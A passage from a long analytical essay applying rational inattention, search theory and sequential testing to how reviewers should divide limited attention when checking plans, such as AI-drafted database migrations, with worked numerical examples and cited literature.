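For the database plan, the first condition is 0.95·e^(−10/λ) + 0.05·e^(100/λ) ≤ 1. The left side is about 8 at λ = 20 and doesn't fall to 1 until λ is about 93. A full check stops being better than approving the plan unread at a λ of about 25, where the effort it takes equals the 5.0 units that perfect information is worth. Between 25 and 93, a glance is still worth the effort, but it needs to be good at picking out the few plans that look worst.

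The exponential in these conditions gives great weight to rare disasters. If V were normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the condition for unread approval would reduce to μ ≥ σ²/(2λ), so a plan with more uncertain results would need a higher average payoff to be approved unread. The database plan has a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of about 24. A normally distributed payoff with those figures would justify unread approval once λ reached about 64. The database plan doesn't justify it until λ reaches 93, because its risk is concentrated in a single large loss.

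### A more reliable planner gets less scrutiny

Solving the same two conditions for p gives the range of flaw rates in which the reviewer should read. At λ = 50, the reviewer should approve unread when the chance of a flaw is below about 2.8% and reject unread when it is above about 20%. Between these limits, the best signal moves the reviewer's estimate to one limit or the other, so about 2.8% of plans approved after reading are flawed, whatever the initial chance of a flaw.

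| Flaw rate of submitted plans | Spent on reading, per plan | Share approved | Flawed plans approved, per 1,000 submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 59% | 16 |
| 5% | 1.2 | 87% | 24 |
| 2% | 0 | 100% | 20 |
| 1% | 0 | 100% | 10 |

Halving the planner's flaw rate from 10% to 5% increases the number of flawed plans that go ahead from 16 to 24 per thousand, because the reviewer reads less and approves more. This is still the right response to a better planner, since many more sound plans also go ahead and the reviewer saves effort. But someone who counted only the flawed plans that go ahead would think the better planner had made things worse. An approved plan becomes less likely to be flawed only once the planner's flaw rate drops below 2.8%, when the reviewer no longer reads the plans.

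Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gets a similar result from a model that measures checking in minutes and doesn't use entropy. A worker checks an AI draft for V minutes. If the draft has a defect, the chance of finding it is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Repairing a defect costs R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later on. For a draft with error rate q, the best checking time is

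V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R),

and zero if q is below q†. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, q† is about 0.85%. Above that level, each tenfold fall in the error rate saves about 11.5 minutes of checking, and the share of drafts that go out with a defect stays at 0.85%. The improvement in the AI system shows up entirely as saved time.

That constant share depends on the detection formula, and Lijo found that it varies under other detection curves. If the worker stops at the first defect instead of reading to the end, better drafting makes the final work slightly worse. Defects remain in 0.60% of drafts when the drafting error rate is 30% and in 0.84% when it is 2%.

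### A price for attention or a fixed supply

In the calculations above, the reviewer can use as much attention as they like, and each unit reduces their payoff by the same amount. Sims's original 2003 model instead sets a fixed limit on how many nats a person can process. For a single problem this makes little difference. Matějka and McKay show that the logit formula still applies, with λ replaced by the *shadow price* of attention, the rate at which extra capacity would improve the verdict.

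The two versions give different results when circumstances change. Suppose both payoffs of the database plan double, to +20 and −200. At a constant price of 20, the reviewer processes about 44% more information, refuses only 3% of sound plans and passes about one flawed plan in 1,900. A reviewer with a fixed capacity who was already using all of it can't process more, so they still refuse 7.7% of sound plans and pass 4.7% of flawed ones. A reviewer with a fixed capacity and only one plan to review also never approves it unread, since they have nothing else to use the capacity on.

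When there are many plans, reviews of unrelated plans draw on the same supply of attention. Maćkowiak and colleagues cite a study of financial contagion in which trouble in one market draws investors' attention away from a healthy one. This happens if investors' capacity for attention is fixed, but not if they can get more at a constant marginal cost. Similarly, if database migrations go badly one week, nobody may look properly at the network changes.

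Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models what happens in academic publishing when AI makes writing easier but the supply of readers' attention stays fixed. Readers can ignore a paper, trust it or verify it, and each author has a known chance of being right. If verification is perfect and reduces the payoff by C units, then under the database payoffs a reviewer should check a plan whenever its chance of a flaw is between C/100 and 1 − C/10. That range is 2% to 80% at C = 2, 5% to 50% at C = 5, and 8% to 20% at C = 8. Once C reaches about 9.1, the peak value of perfect information, the reviewer should never check.

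In Kuhle's model, when papers take less effort to write, more are submitted, and the competition for attention drives C up. The range of papers worth verifying then shrinks from both sides, as readers stop reading unknown authors and stop checking established ones. AI can also make checking easier, but the range widens only if the attention needed for each check falls proportionally faster than the effort of writing. That condition is hard to meet for a company whose AI system can draft fifty plans in the time it used to take to draft one.

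### Can a reviewer choose any signal?

For plans, the most questionable assumption is that a reviewer can get exactly the signal they want. Matějka and McKay motivate the entropy cost with a person who asks yes-or-no questions at a fixed cost each. The average number of questions needed is proportional to the entropy removed. By that measure, finding out whether a plan with a 5% chance of being flawed is sound takes only 0.29 questions on average.

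A reviewer can't ask 0.29 questions about a single plan, but they can get closer to that average by handling plans in batches. They might ask whether any of five plans is flawed, and ask about each one separately only if the answer is yes. This takes about 0.43 questions per plan, and larger, better-designed batches take fewer. But somebody has to read all five plans to answer the first question. If an AI assistant did the reading, entropy might be a realistic measure of the reviewer's effort, but the reviewer would depend on the assistant's answers being right.

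Maćkowiak and colleagues give the example of a prospector who can find out whether there is oil underground only by drilling a test well. A model with one available signal at a fixed cost fits this case better. Some questions about plans are similar. If the only way to learn whether a backup works is to restore it, the reviewer can't choose a quicker, less precise test. The conditions for giving a verdict without reading are then too favorable to reading, because they assume that a brief, well-targeted look is always possible.

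### What a wrong prior does to reading

At λ = 20, a reviewer approves plans unread if they believe that fewer than 0.27% are flawed. The overconfident reviewer from earlier, who puts the rate at one in a thousand, therefore reads nothing and gets a decision quality of 4.5, when 8.54 was available. The suspicious reviewer, who puts it at one in five, reads, but looks mainly for reasons to reject. They refuse 38% of sound plans and get a decision quality of about 5.9. The same suspicion did not harm the verdict when the reviewer had the ready-made summary, but it does when the reviewer can choose what to look for based on that suspicion.

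Overconfidence is still the worse mistake. In Lijo's example, a worker who thinks drafts are ten times as reliable as they are saves about 12 minutes of checking per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall, counting the missed defects, if the true error rate is above 8.5%. A worker who underestimates reliability by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes. It also takes a lot of evidence to justify not checking. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, someone would need to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no defects.

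### Does entropy measure the cost of reading?

*Predicting Choice from Information Costs* (2022) notes that this literature has relied mainly on mutual information, largely because it gives manageable formulas. A well-known weakness, which Bloedel and colleagues describe, is that states matter only through their payoffs, so two states that look alike are no harder to tell apart than two that look nothing alike. For example, if a plan with no backup section and a plan with two commands in the wrong order could both lose the database, a mutual-information cost makes the two flaws equally easy to spot.

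The entropy cost of a signal also depends on the prior. The one-page summary provides 0.062 nats at a 5% flaw rate but only 0.013 at a 1% flaw rate, so it costs less than a quarter as much to read, even though the page is the same length. If reading it always cost 1.24 units, the reviewer should stop when the flaw rate fell below about 2.8%. With an entropy cost at λ = 20, it remains worth reading down to about 1.8%. The entropy model may therefore understate how soon a reviewer should stop reading a fixed-length page as the planner improves.

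Several alternatives try to fix these problems:

- *Posterior-separable costs*, from Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2017), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, allow measures of uncertainty other than entropy. In the most common version, the cost of a signal is the expected fall in whatever measure the modeler chooses.
- *Log-likelihood-ratio costs*, from Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *The Cost of Information*, assign a separate difficulty to telling each pair of states apart. Two independent tests cost the sum of their separate costs, so calling 100 customers costs ten times as much as calling 10.
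- *Neighborhood-based costs* and *nested entropy* make similar states harder to distinguish. With nested entropy, which Bloedel and colleagues introduce, a reviewer first learns what general type of plan they have and then looks for differences within that type.
- Ui's *α-information* has one extra parameter, α, which controls how strongly people respond to higher stakes. Mutual information is the case α = −1.

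Pomatto and colleagues say that their log-likelihood-ratio cost describes producing information, whereas the entropy cost describes processing it. A newspaper produces information when it reports a story, and its readers process it. Reading a plan is mostly processing, but restoring a backup to see whether it works is production. The choice between the two costs matters most at high accuracy. If two states are equally likely, and so are errors in both directions, improving a test from 90% to 99.9% accuracy less than doubles its entropy cost but almost quadruples its log-likelihood-ratio cost. The entropy cost of certainty is finite (0.69λ for a coin toss), while the log-likelihood-ratio cost rises without limit as accuracy approaches 100%.

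The logit formula and the exact percentages in the database example depend on using entropy to measure uncertainty, but the two limits arise more generally. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) use the common version of posterior-separable costs in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, and their analysis of problems with two states shows the same pattern. A reviewer either reads nothing or reads until their estimate reaches one of two fixed points. The positions of those points depend on the measure of uncertainty. For some measures the lower point can be zero, in which case the reviewer never approves a plan without reading some of it.

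Ui's information costs can also remove the lower limit. Laboratory subjects respond less to higher stakes than entropy costs predict, and Ui estimates from one set of experiments that α is around 3. For any α above −1, Ui's conditions imply that unread approval is never optimal if the loss from a flaw exceeds 2/(1 + α) times the unit cost of information, however rare flaws are. This holds because the reviewer can choose a check that raises no false alarms and whose information cost falls in proportion to the flaw rate. A real check that takes ten minutes per plan still takes ten minutes when flaws are rarer.

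The amount of reading must still fall as the planner improves, whatever the cost function. When p is below the approval threshold, perfect information about the database plan is worth 100p, so a reviewer whose average reading cost is higher than 100p would do better to approve every plan unread. If the planner makes a fatal mistake once in ten thousand plans, reading is worth at most 0.01 units per plan.

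## Dividing reading time among the parts of a plan

So far, the reviewer has chosen how closely to read a plan as a whole. But the reviewer also has to divide the reading time among its parts, since ten minutes spent on the commands that copy customer records leaves less time for the step that deletes the old tables. Search theory, sequential testing and rational inattention each provide a rule for dividing the time. All three rules score each part separately, so they divide the time badly when two parts matter only in combination.

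### A fixed amount of reading time

Search theory is about how to look for hidden things with limited effort. Koopman (1953), in *The Optimum Distribution of Effort*, asked how to divide limited effort between two related tasks, and later work extended the question to many hiding places. In Iida (1984), for example, a target is hidden in one of several boxes, and the reward for finding it depends on the box. The same mathematics applies to a reviewer who looks for flaws in several parts of a plan and corrects the ones they find.

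Suppose a part has a flaw with probability p, and missing the flaw costs L. Reading the part for time t finds the flaw with probability 1 − e^(−at), where a is the speed at which the reviewer finds flaws there. (Lijo's model of checking AI drafts used the same curve.) Reading for time t then avoids an expected loss of

pL(1 − e^(−at)),

and a little more reading avoids further losses at the rate

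pLa·e^(−at).

If this rate is higher in one part than in another, the reviewer should move time to the part with the higher rate. In the best division, the rate is therefore the same in every part that gets any time. Call that rate μ, the value of the last unit of time. Solving for t gives

t = max(0, (1/a) ln(pLa/μ)),

with μ set so that the times add up to the time available.

Here is a larger migration than the one in the running example, with a = 1 for every part:

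| Part | Chance of a flaw | Loss if missed | Expected loss | Time out of 2 units | Time out of 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting old tables | 4% | 200 | 8 | 1.35 | 2.59 |
| Copying records | 8% | 50 | 4 | 0.65 | 1.90 |
| Moving traffic | 10% | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Naming new tables | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The deletion step gets the most time even though it is the least likely to have a flaw. The traffic step gets no time until the reviewer has about 3.5 units of time, and the naming scheme gets none until they have about 10.4. With five units, reading lowers the expected loss to 0.6 in each of the first three parts. The naming scheme's expected loss is below 0.6 without any reading.

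This division avoids losses of 7.8 with two units of time and 11.2 with five. Splitting the time evenly avoids only 5.2 and 9.3. A reviewer who doesn't want to work with logarithms can divide the time in proportion to expected loss, which here avoids 7.6 and 11.1.

A clearly written part needs less reading time and ends up safer. If better layout made the copying step four times as fast to check, its reading time would fall from 1.90 to 0.82 at the same μ, and its remaining expected loss would fall from 0.6 to 0.15. If the traffic step were so badly written that flaws took twice as long to find, reading it would at first avoid losses at a rate of only 0.5, which is below μ, so the reviewer would skip it. This is one reason to keep Drexler's rule that a poor explanation counts against a plan, since a planner could otherwise hide a flaw by making the text around it tedious. A later section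 covers planners who want approval, and why a reviewer might read unpredictably in response.

The parts of a plan share a fixed amount of reading time, as whole plans do. If the planner adds a fifth part with an expected loss of 8, the reading time for the deletion step falls from 2.59 to 1.90 units and the traffic step gets none, even though neither step has changed.

The exponential curve assumes that a flaw the reviewer hasn't found yet is equally likely to turn up in any minute. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) noted that this is fairly realistic for many military searches but not for some other uses, and extended the theory to detection curves of any shape. The assumption may also be unrealistic for reading a plan, because a reviewer often has to understand a step before they can see anything wrong with it.

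Suppose each part takes one unit of time to understand, and only reading after that finds flaws. With two units, the reviewer should spend both on the deletion step, which avoids a loss of 5.1. The earlier split of 1.35 and 0.65 would avoid only 2.3, because the reviewer would not spend long enough on the copying step to find any flaws. With five units, the reviewer should read two parts instead of three. A reviewer with limited time should read fewer parts when each part takes longer to understand.

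### When one flaw is enough to reject

A reviewer who can only approve or reject a plan can reject it and stop reading once they find a fatal flaw, so the order in which they read its parts matters.

This is a case of the sequential testing problem, in which someone pays to test the components of a system one at a time until they know whether it works. *Sequential testing of complex systems* (Ünlüyurt, 2004) reviews the early research, and *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) covers the two decades since. For a system that fails if any component fails, R. Butterworth showed in 1972 that it is best to test components in increasing order of cost divided by chance of failure. The reviewer should therefore start with the part that has the highest chance of a flaw per minute of reading.

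Suppose three parts have a 5%, 2% and 10% chance of a fatal flaw and take 2, 1 and 10 minutes to read. Their chances per minute are 2.5%, 2% and 1%, so the reviewer should read them in that order. The average reading time is

2 + 0.95 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.98 × 10 = 12.26 minutes.

Starting with the riskiest part and then taking the others in order of risk gives

10 + 0.90 × 2 + 0.90 × 0.95 × 1 ≈ 12.66 minutes.

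The saving is only 24 seconds because about 84% of these plans have no flaw, and a sound plan takes 13 minutes to read in any order. For flawed plans alone, the better order cuts the average from 10.9 minutes to 8.4.

Comparing two neighboring parts shows why the rule works. Reading the 5% part first gives the reviewer a 5% chance of skipping the 2% part, which takes one minute, so it saves 0.05 minutes on average. Reading the 2% part first gives a 2% chance of skipping the 5% part, which takes two minutes, so it saves 0.04 minutes. The size of the loss doesn't matter, because any fatal flaw leads to rejection and the reviewer reads everything before approving. A reviewer who can't read everything also has to account for the size of the losses, so the search-theory rule applies again.

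A plan that can survive some faults needs much less reading. Suppose the same three parts back each other up, so that the plan fails only if at least two of them are faulty. The reviewer should read the two short parts first, which takes three minutes. If both are fine, the reviewer can approve the plan, and if both are faulty, the reviewer can reject it. The ten-minute part matters only when exactly one of the short parts is faulty, which happens 6.8% of the time, so the average reading time is 3.68 minutes.

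In another version, the reviewer already knows that a plan has exactly one flaw, perhaps because a trial run failed, and wants to find it. The order is the same, but the reviewer never has to read the last part, since a flaw that isn't in the first two must be there. Finding the flaw takes about 2.7 minutes on average.

The ordering rule assumes that the reviewer can read the parts in any order, that reading a part always reveals its flaw, and that flaws are independent. Plans often violate all three assumptions. For example, if step 9 makes sense only to someone who has read step 4, the reviewer must read step 4 first, which is a precedence constraint. Ünlüyurt reports that the problem is NP-complete with general precedence constraints, and also when test results can depend on each other in any way, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

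That is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a twelve-step plan, which has about 479 million possible orders, few enough for a computer to handle. Estimating the probabilities is harder. Ünlüyurt notes that papers applying this theory to real data are quite rare, and suggests methods that allow for errors in the estimated costs and probabilities. Many reviewers may simply read the parts in the order they appear, which a later section examines.

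### When the reviewer has to choose a number

A reviewer may also have to choose a number, such as how many hours to take the service offline for the migration. Rational inattention has a simple rule for choices like this, called the Gaussian rule because it assumes the reviewer's uncertainty is normally distributed.

Suppose the right length for the outage is the sum of the times needed for copying, testing and restarting. The loss grows with the square of the error, so being one hour off costs 1 unit and being two hours off costs 4. In the version that Maćkowiak and colleagues describe, the reviewer learns about each component separately and gives it an attention level between 0 (ignore it) and 1 (learn it exactly):

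ξ = max(0, 1 − λ/(2rb²σ²)).

Here r is the penalty on squared error, b is how strongly the component affects the right answer, and σ is the standard deviation of the reviewer's uncertainty about it. The reviewer gives a component no attention if rb²σ², which combines stakes and uncertainty, is at most λ/2.

In the outage example, r and b are both 1. Suppose the standard deviations are six hours for copying, four for testing and two for restarting. At λ = 20, the cutoff is a variance of 10, or a standard deviation of about 3.2 hours. Attention is therefore 0.72 for copying, 0.38 for testing and zero for restarting. If copying will take ten hours longer than expected, the reviewer adds 7.2 hours to the outage on average, but they add nothing if restarting will take longer than expected.

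The Gaussian rule is the search-theory rule in different units. The search formula gives exactly the number of nats that the Gaussian rule assigns to each component if the expected loss is rb²σ², the speed is 2, and μ equals λ. Reading lowers the expected loss from copying and from testing to 10 each and leaves the loss from restarting at 4.

The idea that the reviewer learns about each component separately is an extra assumption. Maćkowiak and colleagues show that without it, the reviewer would learn only about the total, because the outage depends only on the total. In the example, learning only about the total lowers the expected loss from 24 to 10 and takes slightly less attention. If somebody can supply a good estimate of the total, it could therefore be more useful than careful reading of any component.

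They also describe a manager who sets the prices of two competing products. The manager should attend most to the difference between the products' market conditions, and only to that difference if attention takes enough effort. Similarly, the danger of the deletion in step 11 depends on whether it comes before or after the backup test, which a reviewer can't tell from either step alone.

### Details that matter only together

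Suppose the company loses its records only if the copied records contain errors and the backup is also corrupt. The two faults are independent and each has a 5% chance, so the chance of disaster is 0.25%. The payoffs are the usual +10 and −100.

If the reviewer checks the backup and finds it corrupt, the chance of disaster rises to 5%. This is still below the 9.1% threshold, so they approve anyway. The same is true if they check only the copied records, so neither check has any value by itself. Checking both lets the reviewer reject the one plan in 400 that has both faults, which is worth 0.25 units.

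A reviewer who ranks checks by their separate values would do neither. One who considers only whether to do both could also go wrong. If each check takes time worth 0.2 units, doing both every time takes 0.4 units, which is more than the checks are worth. But the reviewer can check the backup first and look at the records only if the backup is corrupt. The first check is worth doing only because it shows when to do the second. This sequence takes 1.05 checks on average, or 0.21 units of time, slightly less than the 0.25 gained.

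Sometimes reading one detail alone doesn't change the reviewer's estimate. Suppose the old database stores prices in dollars and the new one stores them in cents, so the migration must multiply every price by 100 exactly once. The export step does this in half of plans, and the import step does it in half of plans, independently of the export step. So in half of plans either both steps multiply or neither does, and the prices come out wrong. Reading one step leaves the chance of an error at 50%, because neither step is wrong on its own, while reading both shows whether the plan is wrong.

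### Choosing parts one at a time

*Greedy selection* is a common way to choose what to read. The reviewer picks the most informative part, then the part that adds the most to it, and so on until time runs out. This works well if information has diminishing returns, meaning that each part adds less the more the reviewer has already read.

Krause and Guestrin (2012) show in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* that greedy selection removes at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the uncertainty that the best selection would remove when two conditions hold. The parts are independent once the hidden state is known, so any connection between them comes from the state, and they all take equally long to read. If only two parts are chosen, the guarantee is 75%. No fast method can guarantee more than 63% in general unless P = NP, which would mean that all NP-complete problems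 have fast solutions.

When parts take different amounts of time to read, the reviewer should choose the part that offers the most information per minute. To keep the 63% guarantee, they must also try every possible set of three parts as a starting point. A twelve-step plan has only 220 such sets, so a program could easily try them all.

The price example violates Krause and Guestrin's condition because, in a sound plan, a reviewer who knows that the export step multiplies prices can infer that the import step doesn't. Krause and Guestrin use the same logical structure, exclusive or, to show that information can have increasing returns. Reading either step alone gains the reviewer nothing, so greedy selection has no basis for choosing either one.

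The 63% guarantee also applies only to reducing uncertainty, and a page can reduce uncertainty without improving the verdict. Suppose 1% of plans are flawed, and the one-page summary has a gap in 80% of flawed plans and 10% of sound ones. A gap raises the chance of a flaw to only about 7.5%, so the reviewer still approves and the page alone is worth nothing. If a second summary is equally reliable, and independent of the first given whether the plan is flawed, gaps in both raise the chance to about 39% and the reviewer rejects. The two pages together are worth about 0.54 units.

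Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that the value of information for decisions doesn't always have diminishing returns, even in simple models of this kind, because it may take several observations to justify a different action. A reviewer who picks parts by how much uncertainty each removes would open the first summary, while one who picks by immediate effect on the verdict wouldn't. But the first reviewer may also spend time reducing uncertainty that could never change the verdict.

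One compromise is to calculate the effect on the verdict for pairs of parts as well as single parts. A twelve-step plan has 66 pairs in addition to the 12 single steps. This would catch the backup and price examples but miss a disaster that needs three separate faults. Krause and Guestrin show that calculating the value of a set of observations exactly becomes intractable as the set grows, even in simple models. A later section describes a tested rule for sending human effort to parts of a review.

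### Why a little reading can be worth nothing

Increasing returns can also occur within a single part. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no marginal value. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* explains that the marginal value must then rise over some range, unless the information is useless at every level, because free information can't make a decision-maker worse off.

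Suppose a reviewer skims the database plan and forms an impression that it is either fine or wrong. The impression is correct with probability q, whether or not the plan is flawed. At a 5% flaw rate, a bad impression changes the verdict only if it is at least 1.9 times as likely for a flawed plan as for a sound one. This requires q to be above 65.5%. The value of the impression is

max(0, 14.5q − 9.5).

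Skimming that is 60% accurate is therefore worth nothing, although it is more accurate than a coin toss. Skimming is worth 2.1 units at 80% accuracy and the full 5.0 at 100%.

This can make spreading attention evenly a bad idea. Suppose a plan consists of ten migrations, each with the usual payoffs and a 5% flaw rate, and the reviewer can approve or reject each one separately. Accuracy on each migration starts at 50% and rises by five percentage points per minute spent reading it. If the reviewer has thirty minutes and spends three on each migration, they reach 65% accuracy on all ten and gain nothing. If they read three migrations for ten minutes each and approve the other seven unread, they gain 15 units.

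In the search-theory model, by contrast, the first moment of reading is worth the most. The results differ because of what the reviewer learns. A short search has a small chance of finding a definite flaw, which is enough to reject the plan, while a short skim will almost certainly change the reviewer's opinion, but too little to affect the decision. A reviewer with two spare minutes therefore seems better off searching for every "delete" command than skimming the text.

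Researchers have worked out when Radner and Stiglitz's result holds. *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* notes that their assumption of finitely many states and signals excludes most models where people choose how much to learn, and gives more general conditions. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives a condition that depends only on the information, not on the payoffs. Whitmeyer (2024) shows that whether the result holds also depends on how one measures the amount of information, since one natural measure gives diminishing returns throughout and another almost never does.

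### Correlated parts and flaws between steps

Flaws in different parts often have a common cause. Suppose the planner adapted steps 5 and 9 from the same script. Each has a 5% chance of a flaw, but if one is flawed, the other is flawed 60% of the time. A reviewer who reads step 5 carefully and finds it sound can lower the estimated chance of a flaw in step 9 from 5% to about 2.1%. In the search formula with a = 1, this cuts the reading time for step 9 by almost 0.9 units at the same μ. If step 5 is flawed, the estimate for step 9 rises to 60%, and a reviewer who is correcting the plan should read step 9 next.

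The reviewer should therefore adjust how they divide their time as they read. *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (2019) models this kind of choice. At each instant, a decision-maker divides a fixed budget of attention among several sources and decides whether to stop. In one example, a governor allocates a limited number of tests among testing centers each day.

When parts of a plan are correlated, the part the reviewer knows least about isn't always the best one to read. Krause and Guestrin found this with temperature sensors in a building. Sensors placed where uncertainty was highest often ended up at the edges of the area. Part of their range was wasted there, because a sensor mostly provides information about its surroundings. Likewise, an unusual appendix may be the part the reviewer knows least about, but reading it may reveal little about the other steps. A script that six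 steps share is probably a better place to start.

When quantities are correlated, observing a few of them can reveal a lot about the rest. In a test of lighting control in a real building, Krause and Guestrin let three sensors take readings in some of ten hourly slots. One well-timed reading per sensor each day worked nearly as well as reading in every slot. But the steps of a plan may be much less correlated than light levels from one hour to the next, so a reviewer who finds step 10 sound may learn very little about step 11.

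Flaws between steps, such as a deletion that comes before the backup test, are harder to find. Each command may be correct on its own, so a reviewer who scores the steps separately could give both a low priority. To include such a flaw in the search model, the reviewer can treat the pair as a part with its own reading speed, loss and chance of a flaw.

Rather than compare all 66 pairs of steps in a twelve-step plan, the reviewer could list the steps that use the backup or the old tables and compare only those. If there are four such steps, they form six pairs. Reading the four together also saves time, because the reviewer has to remember how the tables work only once. Ünlüyurt describes models of batch testing with a similar structure, where each batch has a fixed cost plus a cost for each test. The list could miss a step that affects the backup without mentioning it.

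### Looking for proof or disproof

The reviewer must also decide what kind of evidence to look for. Suppose they can use either the automated test, which catches 60% of flawed plans without false alarms, or a trial run that passes 60% of sound plans and no flawed ones. At a 5% flaw rate, the automated test is worth 3.0 units. If a plan doesn't pass the trial run, the chance that it is flawed rises to about 11.6%, and the reviewer rejects it. The reviewer then avoids every disaster but also rejects sound plans that make up 38% of all plans, so the trial run is worth only 1.2 units.

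For a suspicious plan with a 40% chance of a flaw, the ranking reverses. The reviewer would reject this plan unread. If the automated test finds nothing, the chance of a flaw is still 21%, so they would still reject the plan, and the test is worth nothing. The trial run is worth 3.6, because it lets them approve the plans it proves sound. In both cases, the reviewer does better to look for evidence against the verdict they would otherwise give.

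This changes when the reviewer can keep looking. Che and Mierendorff (2019), in *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention*, study someone who chooses between two actions and can look for conclusive evidence of either state. Searching takes time, and they can stop whenever they like. The best strategy depends on how sure they are at the start:

- Someone who is very sure should act immediately.
- Someone who is fairly sure should look for evidence that they are wrong. If none turns up, they grow more confident and eventually act without proof.
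- Someone who is unsure should look for proof of the state they think more likely, provided that searching is cheap enough. If none turns up, they become less sure, then divide their attention equally between the two kinds of evidence until they find proof.

In an earlier draft, Che and Mierendorff give an example with at most two searches. A correct choice is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −1, and each search subtracts 0.125 and has an 85% chance of finding the evidence sought, if it exists. A person who is more than 93% sure should act at once. Someone 73% to 93% sure should search once for evidence against their view, and someone less sure should search for evidence in favor of it.

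At 70%, for example, looking once for evidence against their view and then acting leads to a wrong choice 4.5% of the time. Looking for proof, and looking again if the first search fails, leads to a wrong choice 1.6% of the time. This second strategy takes 1.4 searches on average, but the extra accuracy slightly outweighs the delay, giving an expected payoff of 0.793 compared with 0.785.

Looking for confirming evidence is therefore not always a mistake. The forum post *is the confirmation bias really a bias* makes a similar case. It cites a 2022 paper by the economist Weijie Zhong in which people can choose any type of information and the best strategy can include looking for confirmation. But when an ordinary database plan has a 5% chance of a fatal flaw, the reviewer is usually fairly sure the plan is sound, and should look for what could be wrong.

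Che and Mierendorff's model also predicts that a doubtful reviewer will be slower and more accurate than a confident one, because the doubtful reviewer waits for proof while the confident one eventually approves without it. In the previous section's entropy model, by contrast, the reviewer reads until their estimate reaches one of two fixed limits, whatever their initial doubts.

That prediction depends on having conclusive proof for both states. A reviewer can often prove that a plan is flawed by pointing to a single command, but proving that it is sound is much harder, since even a successful trial run on a copy of the database doesn't test whatever is different about the real one.

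## How an honest summary changes what the reviewer reads next

A summary changes the reviewer's estimate of whether the plan is sound, which changes how much of the full plan they read. If they read less, they can lose more information than they gained from the summary, so an accurate summary sometimes leads to worse verdicts.

The summarizer in this section could be a colleague or an AI system that has read all forty pages. It is honest and wants the right verdict, but doesn't bear the reviewer's reading effort. Because reading takes effort, leaving something out can improve the verdict, even though Blackwell's theorem seems to imply that the summarizer should hand over everything.

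### The reviewer's interest and the company's

At λ = 20, the database reviewer stops before reaching certainty, because gaining the last 0.96 units of decision quality would take 1.94 units of effort. A company that cares only about the verdicts would want the reviewer to continue, but it usually can't see how carefully anyone reads.

Leaving material out of a plan can help the company if the reviewer then reads the rest more closely, but it doesn't help the reviewer, who could have skipped that material anyway.

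How far the two interests diverge depends on whether the company or the reviewer bears the burden of reading. If the company pays the reviewer by the hour, reading also costs the company money, so net value is a sensible measure for both. If the burden is mostly tedium, or the reviewer has to fit the reading in around other work, the company's interest is closer to decision quality alone.

### One issue or several

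In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) prove that giving full information is best in every decision problem if and only if there is a single issue, meaning two states. If a plan can only be sound or fatally flawed, reading can only help the reviewer tell which it is. The reviewer may read less than the company would like, but can't spend the effort on the wrong question.

With three or more states, the reviewer chooses what to learn about as well as how much to learn. Withholding one distinction can then lead them to learn about another that matters more for the verdict. The theorem implies only that withholding helps in some problems with several issues.

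*Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) gives an example in which a teacher prepares a student for an exam. The answer θ to each question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student can answer with any number a from −1 to 1 and scores 4 − (a − θ)². The teacher cares only about the score. The student cares about the score minus the effort of learning, which is κ times the average squared distance between the student's beliefs before and after the lesson.

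The student bothers to tell two neighboring messages apart only if

|a − a′| ≥ √κ · ‖v − v′‖,

where v and v′ are the beliefs that the two messages lead to, and a and a′ are the resulting answers. The left side is how much the distinction changes the answer, and the right side reflects the effort of making it.

Suppose the three answers are equally common and κ is 0.8. If the lesson labels every answer correctly, "true" and "uncertain" call for answers that are 1 apart, but the right side is about 1.26. The student therefore learns only to sort the questions into two groups, one with all the true answers and one with all the false ones. The uncertain answers are split evenly between the groups, so the student doesn't learn which ones they are. They answer 2/3 for every question in the first group and −2/3 for every question in the second.

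The teacher can do better by labeling about 21% of the true and false answers "uncertain", as long as the student knows this rule. This brings the labels closer together, so the right side falls to 1 and the student is just willing to tell all three apart. The student's old shortcut also works less well, because some true and false answers are now labeled "uncertain".

| Lesson, at κ = 0.8 | Average score | Student's effort | Score minus effort |
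|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer labeled correctly | 3.78 | 0.18 | 3.60 |
| 21% of true and false answers labeled "uncertain" | 3.86 | 0.36 | 3.50 |

The teacher gets a higher score, and the student would have preferred the complete lesson.

Lipnowski and colleagues call this strategy *downplaying*. When learning takes more effort, the teacher should switch to *exaggerating*, or labeling uncertain answers as true or false. At κ = 1, for example, calling every uncertain answer "true" gives an average score of 3.83, compared with 3.78 for the complete lesson. The student makes more mistakes than under downplaying, but each is half as large. When the answers are equally common, the complete lesson is best up to κ = 0.5, downplaying from there to about 0.86, and exaggerating from there to 2. Beyond that, the student learns nothing from any lesson.

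Companies seem unlikely to adopt such rules for plans. Downplaying would mean describing some migrations that will run late as on schedule, to keep the reviewer interested. Leaving out a whole topic is easier to defend, and courts already do something similar. Lipnowski and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by Lester, Persico and Visschers in which a judge decides which evidence a jury may consider, and the jurors then choose which of it to examine. In some of that paper's examples, excluding evidence leads to fewer wrong sentences.

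### All the details or an executive summary

Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, ask whether to give the boss "all the details" or just an "executive summary". In their model, approving a plan is worth s, which can be positive or negative, and rejecting it is worth 0. The stakes are high when s is far from zero. The summarizer decides in advance which message to send for each value of s, and the reviewer then decides how carefully to read the message.

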